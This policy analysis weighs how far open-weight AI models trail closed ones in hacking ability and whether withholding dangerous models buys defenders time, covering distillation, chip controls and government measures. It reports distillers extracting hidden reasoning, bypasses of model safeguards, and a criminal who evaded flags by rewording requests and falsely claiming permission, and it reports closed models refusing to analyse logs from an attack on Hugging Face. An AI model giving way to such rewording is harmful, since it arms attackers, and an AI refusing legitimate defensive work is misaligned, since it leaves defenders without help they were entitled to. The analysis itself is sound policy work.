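Neither side has put a figure in months on the effect. The closest attempt is Epoch AI's estimate of how much compute distillation saves, which rests on three comparisons:

- When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the students reached their scores with several times less pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond, and with hundreds of times less on a mathematics test. Such a large difference between two tests makes either one a poor guide to general ability.
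- Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training method, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.
- OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from. Even so, people voting on pairs of answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time.

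From these, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs several-fold, but less than tenfold. The formula in the previous section converts that into time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 16-fold a year, the median in the MIRI post, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs ten months to catch up. If distillation cuts the compute it needs threefold, the remaining gap is 3.3-fold and the wait is about five months, so distillation saves about five months. At Epoch's slower rate of sixfold a year, it would save seven months, and at 60-fold a year, about three.

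These figures are rough. The true saving could be larger, because developers were already distilling when researchers measured the faster rates, and compute needs might fall more slowly without distillation. It would be smaller if a developer that lost access to closed models paid experts for training data or spent more on its own reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that distillation cannot fully replace reinforcement learning, because a model also has to learn from its own trial and error.

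The saving could be greater for a single dangerous skill than for general ability. Epoch AI expects much larger gains for developers who care only about narrow capabilities, and Z.ai chose to train for one of these, hacking. In October, Anthropic said Z.ai had tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

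### Defences against distillation

Closed models work through a problem in a long internal text, the chain of thought, before answering. Developers usually show users only a summary. The full text contains steps that the answer leaves out, so it is valuable training data, and distillers have tried to make models reveal it.

In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 per cent. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts. OpenAI followed on 20 November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attackers' success rate at recovering the reasoning behind an earlier answer fell from 54 per cent for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to 0.2 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Their success rate at recovering reasoning in the current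 request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent.

Accounts from China support the claim that distillation has become harder. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company told the news site 36Kr that data the team once obtained in one attempt might now take ten. Someone in the AI data business said the added difficulty might affect Chinese models even more than the chip restrictions do. Both are anonymous opinions, but a tenfold increase fits the lower end of Anthropic's range.

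Even if defences block most of the data, enough may get through to be useful. At 10,000 tokens each, the 200 million exchanges that Anthropic counted by September come to 2 trillion tokens. If the new defences had blocked 99 per cent of that, 20 billion tokens would have got through, five times what it took to distil R1. But several developers would have had to share those tokens, and Anthropic's percentages refer mainly to hidden reasoning, which makes up an unknown part of the total.

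OpenAI's own research also raises doubts about how much hiding the reasoning achieves. The company trained two versions of one pretrained student model on a stronger model's coding and defensive security work. One version's training data included the exact reasoning, while the other's included only what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the version trained on the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further reinforcement learning, it led only when both versions could use the most computing power tested for each answer, and the other version did better with less.

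Both students had learned from the stronger model, so the experiment measures only what hidden reasoning adds, not the full value of distillation. A competitor who collects only visible answers can apparently make up much of the difference with its own training. The remaining advantage may still matter for serious hacking, since GLM-5.3 worked for 12 to 48 hours on each Firefox exploit. OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning could limit how much hacking ability transfers.

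Distillers can also switch to a different teacher. By early December, Chinese developers were rushing to extract abilities from Google's latest Gemini models because Anthropic and OpenAI had made theirs harder to copy, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. Defences at two companies therefore lengthen the lag only to the extent that other companies' models are worse teachers.

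### Methods that spread through papers and staff

A method can spread without anyone copying a model's outputs. Researchers read each other's papers, talk and change jobs, and competitors learn from a successful release that an approach works. After OpenAI released o1, several other developers had reasoning models within months, some trained with several times less compute. Epoch AI has heard, though only as hearsay, that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks.

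Epoch AI's best-documented example comes from biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release, before DeepMind had published the details. RoseTTAFold was nearly as accurate, scoring about 80 per cent on a measure on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90.

Epoch AI doubts that this kind of copying could offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute. The leaders can learn from their followers too, and open models are particularly easy to study because their weights are public. Staff also move both ways, and the leaders pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests they cannot simply look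 up what works.

Copying a new method also takes time. Even a developer that understood the method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, which is longer than some of the recorded lags. Moonshot opened its interface to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 52 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched on the Progress Index. Moonshot could hardly have copied Fable 5.1 from scratch in that time. It must have already been working along similar lines, perhaps adding further training to an existing model, which takes less time than training a new one.

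Shared knowledge therefore probably explains why open developers work on the right problems, and distillation explains more of how they solve them with less compute. Epoch AI also considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how these developers keep up, and sees no reason to expect developers with less compute to invent methods faster than the leaders.

### The choice to publish

Only a few developers have set the open frontier, and their policies change. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay that open models were the way forward, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B nearly matched the best closed models. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Meta reportedly planned to keep its next leading model closed and "eventually" offer open versions. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while publishing smaller ones. Baidu moved toward openness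 by publishing ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek-R1's success, but it may have reversed course since.

These decisions leave Chinese companies, chiefly Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, at the front of open-weight AI. Epoch AI has found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023, with gaps of 4 to 14 months. Its average lag for open models over nearly the same period was 3.5 months. Different ways of averaging may account for part of the difference, but Meta's open models in 2024 also made the open lag shorter than the Chinese one. Now that Meta no longer leads, the open lag depends much more on what Chinese companies can build and choose to publish.

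Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, when the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If the Chinese leaders stopped publishing, the lag would climb gradually from 93 days rather than jump to 177, because people would still have Kimi's weights. If American open models kept trailing by about 175 days, as Ergo did at release, one would match Kimi around 23 February 2027. From then on, the lag at release would be about six months, compared with 64 days for Kimi.

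This calculation relies on a single American model, and the real lag could be shorter. Other developers could keep training Kimi's published weights, as Z.ai did when it made GLM-5.3 from the same base as GLM-5.2. Smaller American developers are also improving. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, has matched Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B on the Intelligence Index, though Qwen had been out for months. If every developer stopped publishing and nobody improved on Kimi, the lag would reach 16 months by the end of 2027.

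### Chip access and the nine-month estimate

Chinese developers also face a growing shortage of chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres abroad. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for large rentals. The threshold is roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times from 26 November. Under the assumptions used earlier, Kimi K2.5's final training run would take three months on 2,500 H100s and ten months on 750.

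Anonymous sources told Reuters about delays at Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source said the delay was partly due to defences against distillation, and that the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not arrive until about the middle of 2027. The Business Times also cites a report by The Information that Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

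Tom's Hardware combined these reports into its estimate that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. It also cited a Bloomberg report that the new rules had left data centres in the region with spare capacity, which suggests that Chinese customers had been renting a good deal of it. Tom's Hardware does not show how it arrived at nine months, but a simple calculation tests whether the figure is plausible. If open records arrive at regular intervals $I$ and each new model trails by $L$ on its release date, the current lag averages

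$$\bar{K} = L + \frac{I}{2}.$$

Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the frontier by 64 days, or about two months, when it was released. With a new record every six months, the lag averages five months. If the interval doubles to twelve months, the lag reaches 14 months just before each release and averages eight, even though each new model is as close to the frontier on its release date as before. Nine months is therefore a reasonable estimate if Moonshot's interval doubles and no one else fills the gap.

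But other releases have usually filled such gaps. Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both came out between Moonshot's major releases and still set records for open-weight models. If GLM-5.5 came out at the end of March 2027 and beat Kimi K3.1 Pro, the current lag would peak at about seven months.

Chinese chips cannot soon replace American ones. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin performs 50 quadrillion when running models. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips anyway. A Moonshot source told Reuters that computing capacity in China could not make up for the loss of overseas access.

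Chip limits also make distillation harder, because a developer needs chips to train on the answers it collects. Anthropic makes this argument for export controls. A developer short of both chips and closed-model outputs cannot easily make up for one with the other, so restricting both could lengthen the lag more than restricting either alone.

### Signs that the lag may not grow much

On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai claims a new design lets it perform like a model with 2 to 3 trillion. The release shows that a delay to one flagship need not stop a developer from publishing improvements. Moonshot is trying to rent computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. The American rule gives operators already providing covered services 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain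 licences, so some of its effect is still to come.

Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much over two to three years, because export controls and limited domestic production will keep China short of chips. It is less certain about what happens after that. China could smuggle or rent more chips in the meantime and eventually make better ones itself. But the leaders could pull further ahead by using their own models to speed up research. A company with ten times the compute can run many more models as researchers, which could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

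### What happens to the lag if closed models are not on sale

The published estimates of the lag come from years when leading closed developers sold access to most of their best models. Competitors could study those models, train their own on the answers, and use the closed models to grade their own models' output. The estimates are therefore a poor forecast of the lag if closed developers withheld their most dangerous models. Without access to those models, open developers would probably take longer to catch up.

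Mythos Preview is the closest thing to a test of whether restricting access lengthens the lag, and GLM-5.3 nearly matched it after 143 days. But Anthropic kept selling its other Claude models, and OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5. The 143 days therefore show how long it took to nearly match one company's restricted model while competitors could still learn from other strong models.

If every leading closed developer withheld its models above some level of capability, the rough savings calculated earlier imply that the lag would grow by three to seven months. Added to catch-up times of five to eight months, that gives a lag of 8 to 15 months. This estimate depends on Epoch AI's weak guess about distillation, so the true figure could easily fall outside that range. Announcing a withheld model would still show competitors that the capability was possible, and methods would still spread through papers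 and staff. A single strong model left on sale would also reduce the benefit, as the move from Claude and GPT to Gemini suggests.

Trend lines have the same weakness. Mozilla's projection that open models will catch up around August 2027 depends on developers keeping the access to closed models and chips that they had when METR tested their models, but both kinds of access tightened in autumn 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag is weak evidence about the new conditions, because Moonshot opened its interface only 11 days after Anthropic announced its stronger defences and had probably collected most of its training data before then. GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 should be better evidence, because their developers will have done much more of the work under the new restrictions.

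## Whether a lag of this size makes denial feasible

On AISI's tests, open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. Whether that is long enough depends on the goal of denial. Some people want to keep a dangerous capability from attackers permanently, while others want only to give defenders time to prepare.

### Permanent and temporary denial

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at capability level $s$, for example when it can take over a well-defended network unaided. Permanent denial means keeping unrestricted AI at that level away from attackers forever. The open frontier would have to stay below $s$, so that the catch-up time $U(s)$ never ends, and closed developers would have to protect their weights and safeguards indefinitely.

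A longer lag does not meet that requirement. If open models stopped below $s$, their current lag would grow without limit, eventually by about a day every day. If the lag grows more slowly than that, open models still reach $s$, but later. Suppose open models are four months behind when a closed model reaches $s$, and the lag then grows by three months a year. After $t$ months the lag is $4 + 0.25t$, and open models reach $s$ when this equals $t$, after 5.3 months. The growth in the lag gives defenders about 40 extra days.

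Temporary denial only has to outlast the defenders' preparation. If they start $b$ days after a closed model first reaches $s$ and need $P(s)$ days to prepare, the condition is

$$b + P(s) < U(s).$$

The delay $b$ can use up much of the window. For the 150 or so organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June, it took 56 of the 143 days. It can be negative if defenders start preparing for an expected capability before any model has it. Defenders who meet the condition succeed completely, but partial preparation also helps. A company that has fixed half its flaws when the open model arrives is safer than one that has fixed none.

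In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains why permanent denial gets harder every year. A policy can target the frontier, where training costs keep rising, or a fixed capability, which gets cheaper to reproduce over time. A rule to stop novices from engineering smallpox targets a fixed capability. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

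The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that even nuclear controls required an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Those controls were enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

The cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls too quickly to keep attackers out for long. Repeating Kimi K2.6's final training run would cost about €10 million on the assumptions used earlier. If the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling sixfold a year, the cost will be about €1,300 after five years. If it falls threefold a year, the cost will be about €41,000. Five years is a long extrapolation, but criminals could afford either sum. Even if nobody published another model, keeping this capability from attackers permanently would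 eventually require policing small rentals of computing power.

### What four to seven months is worth in capability

The lag in months can be converted into a difference in ability. Suppose the length of task that the best closed models can complete doubles every $D$ months. Open models with a constant lag of $L$ months are where closed models were $L$ months ago, so

$$H_O(t) = H_C(t-L) = \frac{H_C(t)}{2^{L/D}},$$

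where $H_C$ and $H_O$ are the task lengths for closed and open models. The table uses AISI's doubling time for hacking tasks, 4.7 months, and a faster one of four months. The faster rate may fit 2026 better, since the strongest closed models from April onwards beat AISI's trend.

| Lag | Where the lag comes from | Closed advantage, doubling every 4.7 months | Closed advantage, doubling every 4 months |
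|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | AISI, narrow hacking tasks | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 7 months | AISI, simulated company network | 2.8 times | 3.4 times |
| 9 months | Tom's Hardware, Chinese models under tighter controls | 3.8 times | 4.8 times |
| 15 months | Rough upper estimate if all leading closed developers withheld their most dangerous models | 9.1 times | 13.5 times |

A constant lag keeps the ratio between closed and open models' task lengths constant, but the absolute gap grows. Suppose the lag is 4.7 months, exactly one doubling. When closed models can handle 16-hour tasks, open models can handle 8-hour ones. Three doublings later, after about 14 months, closed models can handle 128-hour tasks and open models 64-hour ones, so the gap has grown from 8 hours to 64.

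The growing gap does not protect a company whose network falls to a 16-hour attack. Open models reached 16 hours after 4.7 months and were far past it by the end of the 14 months. They reach every fixed level of danger on the same schedule, whatever happens at the frontier. The growing gap helps only defenders who have the closed model and can use its extra ability for protection.

### Using the window to prepare

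Toner calls the preparation window an adaptation buffer. She rejects trying to keep misusable models scarce indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and requiring safeguards, which she expects would be ineffective and threaten freedom. She would instead lengthen the buffer by continuing to keep the newest models private for a time and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons.

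Much of the preparation she has in mind doesn't require AI. Governments could teach the operators of critical infrastructure what attacks to expect and plan how the economy would recover from a large one. They could also stockpile protective equipment for an epidemic and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

AISI also describes the lag as a short period in which defenders with the best closed systems can act. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic say Project Glasswing gave trusted defenders such a head start. Its members found thousands of flaws, which is the best evidence that a head start of a few months can be useful.

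Police action against cybercriminals gives a rough idea of how much a delay of a few months helps defenders. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the security columnist Tom Uren (2026) describes Operation Endgame, an international campaign that shut down several services for spreading malware. Bumblebee returned after about five months, SystemBC within three and DanaBot within six. The campaign still did lasting damage, because criminals had to rebuild their tools and trusted each other less. The comparison makes denial look somewhat more effective than it is, since police can shut down a service again but nobody can withdraw a published model.

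Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, because several threats could arrive within a few years or a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Something close to the second possibility happened when Z.ai trained the base of GLM-5.2 further to make GLM-5.3. Anyone with enough computing power can do the same with published weights.

### Defenders without access to the best models

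On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), opposing premature restrictions on open models. The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Hugging Face and the security firm CrowdStrike. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, including Amazon and OpenAI, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

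The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because those models can fail or be breached without outsiders noticing.

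The best support for this argument is Hugging Face's experience in July, when closed models refused to analyse the logs of an attack on its systems. Nvidia concluded that defenders need AI they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Z.ai made a similar case when it launched GLM-5.3.

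The episode shows that refusals hurt defenders, but a developer can help defenders without releasing the weights to everyone, by verifying security teams and relaxing its model's refusals for them. Z.ai itself began this way, limiting GLM-5.3's most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. This approach is hard to scale. Anthropic admitted about 200 organisations to Glasswing in two months, and a list that included every hospital, town council and volunteer software maintainer would be far longer and easier for an impostor to join.

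Commercial interests influence both camps. Axios notes that chip and hardware companies gain from every additional model, while Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, earns its revenue from closed models. OpenAI signed the letter even though it mostly sells closed models, so commercial interests do not explain every position.

### Objections to publishing dangerous models

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web, calls Delangue's claim overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. If he is right, giving both the same model at the same time helps the gang more.

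His argument is strongest when combined with the fact that a developer can release a delayed model later but cannot take back one it has published. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to increasingly capable open models for the same reason. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to bypass the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but xAI and Google can still patch them.

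A month after GLM-5.3's release, no other leading open model came close to it at exploits, so Z.ai could probably have given defenders more time by withholding the weights for months instead of two weeks. Toner's proposal for limited delays would cover a case like this.

However, someone would have to decide where to set the threshold. GLM-5.3 can find and fix flaws as well as exploit them, and Fasano and colleagues accept that it also benefits defenders. Developers have no common threshold, and Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Papadatos's rule also depends on every capable developer following it, including those whose governments do not ask them to.

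### Capabilities attackers already have

A lag in months does not show whether open-weight models are already good enough for crime. The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers got a good enough model in June 2026, before GLM-5.3 existed.

Saxe thinks logging deterred attackers more than refusals did. A hacker who uses a closed model leaves a record of targets and methods on the developer's servers, where investigators can find it. GLM-5.2 removed that risk because a gang can run it privately on eight Nvidia H200 cards and train it to accept any request. He expects criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. One of his readers agreed about the danger but was surprised that criminals had not used the DeepSeek V4 models more widely, and suggested that the difficulty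 of deploying large models might explain this.

Uren describes how little skill a criminal needs. The security firm OALABS Research obtained the working files of a man who had hacked at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. His security was so poor that the files included his résumé. He gave vague instructions, and the models researched targets, wrote exploits and collected data. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten requests, and he got past each flag by rewording the request and insisting that he had permission.

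Those were closed models with working safeguards, so attackers who lie well enough can get help before any open model catches up. Uren argues that this happens because legitimate security testing and crime look alike unless the developer knows who is asking. This favours access lists such as Glasswing's over refusals. Criminals could already use closed models for routine hacking, so open models add privacy and a lower price.

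Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from criminals is an "unwinnable battle" and that governments should instead prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 at home. Saxe wants defenders and security vendors to have the best closed models even if some attackers get access too. Both arguments are persuasive for ordinary crime, but weaker for skills that only closed models have shown, such as taking over AISI's hardened Zero Energy network. Denial may still be feasible for those skills until open-weight models catch up.

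### How long preparation takes

A few months is ample time to repair one software flaw, but the Glasswing programme found flaws faster than people could check and patch them.

Preparing whole organisations takes longer. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises them to meet basic security standards and adopt AI-assisted defences. Toner proposes a campaign that would include helping infrastructure operators rework how they handle security. She doesn't say how long this would take, but an operator that must first find money, staff and replacement equipment is unlikely to finish in four months.

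Replacing encryption takes years. American and British officials want organisations to move to encryption that resists quantum computers by the start of 2031, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. In December 2026 that deadline was 49 months away, seven times AISI's longest estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. The target is mainly for large organisations, so smaller ones may need longer.

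In biology, a window of a few months looks too short for most of the work. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months to go from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, even with an emergency effort and enormous funding. Nobody can develop a vaccine in advance against a pathogen that an attacker has yet to choose. Toner therefore suggests general measures, such as broad-spectrum antivirals, vaccine factories that can expand production quickly, disease monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment. Drug development would still be slow, although stockpiling could be done quickly.

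Forecasting can make up some of the difference. Toner thinks the buffer opens as soon as people can clearly see a capability coming. For models that help novices make known pathogens, she believes it opened in early 2025, around the time OpenAI warned that its Deep Research system was close to that point. By December 2026, defenders had therefore had more than a year and a half of warning, far longer than any recent estimate of the lag, though that doesn't show how much they had done with it.

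### The cryptography announcements of December 2026

Encryption became a test of these ideas at the start of December. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that reviewers found the attack surprising in theory but useless in practice, since it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (2026) reports that a group of leading cryptographers concluded the attack would take more computation than known attacks on the current standards.

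Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. Late on 2 December, Washington time, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Apple and others then urged organisations to upgrade as soon as possible. Separately, the NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

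Anthropic shared drafts of its papers on the lattice attack with cryptographers and the US government in November and published them within weeks, but other discoveries may have remained secret. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had been briefed but could not yet give all the details. Some cryptographers inferred that there were other undisclosed discoveries, according to The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’: Tech giants urge encryption overhaul after AI warning*.

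If so, the companies were withholding knowledge of a weakness, as security researchers routinely do until a fix is ready. That differs from Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview, because the companies' statement set no limits on who could use a model. Anthropic did make its latest findings with unreleased Claude models, but only the developer has any new model at first.

A secret mathematical method is harder to contain than a model, because attackers who learn the method may not need AI to use it. Another laboratory, a university or a later open model could find it independently. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* also discusses the risk that someone could steal it from the company that found it. The agencies expect these capabilities to reach criminals and hostile states.

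Denial has to meet a stricter condition for encryption than for software repair, because intelligence agencies can copy encrypted data now and read it once they have a way to break it. If organisations need $P$ years to upgrade, and the data they send in the meantime must stay secret for another $S$ years, then denial has to last longer than $P + S$. The upgrade target is four years away, so a window of several months is too short even for data that loses its value immediately. Public evidence shows no practical break so far, and Knodel believes there is plenty of time to finish upgrading. If one did appear, a lag like those measured so far would give defenders little more than a warning.

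### Newer models against older ones

Some people argue that a fixed danger level matters less than it seems, because defenders can use the newest models against attackers who have older ones. Toner thinks this can partly work in some cases. In software, one can say fairly precisely when it works.

Suppose a model needs capability level $s$ to find a particular flaw. The defender's closed model can find it from day $T_C(s)$ and the attacker's open model from day $T_O(s)$. The defender wins if it can find the flaw, fix it and install the fix in less than $U(s)$, the time between those dates. A company that updates its own servers within days should win easily. Papadatos's hospital could lose because it has yet to install a fix that the software's maker made months earlier.

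New software is a more favourable case because a developer can check each version with the best closed model before releasing it. An attacker with an older model would then find mostly flaws that the check had missed. The check will still miss some, however. GLM-5.3 found a Firefox flaw that Mozilla's earlier scan with Mythos Preview seems to have overlooked. Finding flaws is partly luck, so an older model that makes many attempts can find one that a newer model missed.

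Saxe says defenders have fixed flaws found by AI models far faster than attackers have exploited new zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about), but he gives no figures. Attackers can also wait for a public fix and work backwards from it, as GLM-5.3 did in Epoch AI's Firefox study, so fixing flaws quickly helps only if users also receive the fixes quickly.

The argument is weaker in biology. One generation of models could in principle help develop vaccines against viruses that attackers designed with the previous generation, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute those vaccines while the viruses spread.

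### What governments can do about publication abroad

The United States has not tried to stop developers from publishing weights. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of advanced models. Developers can give government evaluators access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order rules out compulsory licensing or advance approval.

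The resulting framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American press reports, adds that officials might still review open models that later make a leap in capability. The White House does not plan to publish the framework.

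This arrangement could slightly shorten the window. The evaluators would have the model for up to 30 days while most defenders did not. If open developers kept improving at the same pace during the review, the review could use up about a fifth of a 143-day lead like the one between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. The loss would be smaller if open developers needed access to the new model to catch up, or if the evaluators passed on what they learned.

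A policy adviser told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never suited to Kimi K3 or Qwen, because it relies on companies that want Washington's goodwill. Administration officials have discussed other measures, such as making American companies that host Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches, and cutting off American access to the models without a licence. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that in November officials were weighing a requirement that companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

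All three measures would act on law-abiding American users. They could make American companies less dependent on China and might make it harder to rent a hosted model, but a criminal could still download the weights from elsewhere. A congressional report in November recommended that the United States develop strong open models of its own. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this proposal great. He cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, showing that open models received 60 per cent of American requests in August, measured in tokens. An American alternative would address the dependence on China, but if it became the best open model in the world, it would also shorten the lag for attackers.

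The US government can act much more effectively on closed models than on open-weight ones. In June, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 worldwide after the government blocked foreign access to it. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reports that the suspension created an opening for Chinese competitors. Restricting closed models can therefore push legitimate users towards models that no government can switch off.

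The more promising American measures act before a model exists. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right points, although developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Measures that act early include the November rules on remote access to American chips and the joint advisory in which the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The agencies recommended that American developers share information about suspects and subtly alter the answers those suspects receive, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Such measures can lengthen the lag by making open models harder to build, but they do not stop anyone from publishing a finished one.

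China's government could require Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which all fall under its jurisdiction, to wait several months before publishing models with serious hacking skills. That would probably lengthen the window more than any of the restrictions on Chinese models that Washington has discussed, but Beijing has so far chosen not to do it. The Next Web reports that Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing human control over AI. It also cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who notes that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. Z.ai did accept a two-week delay without an order from anyone.
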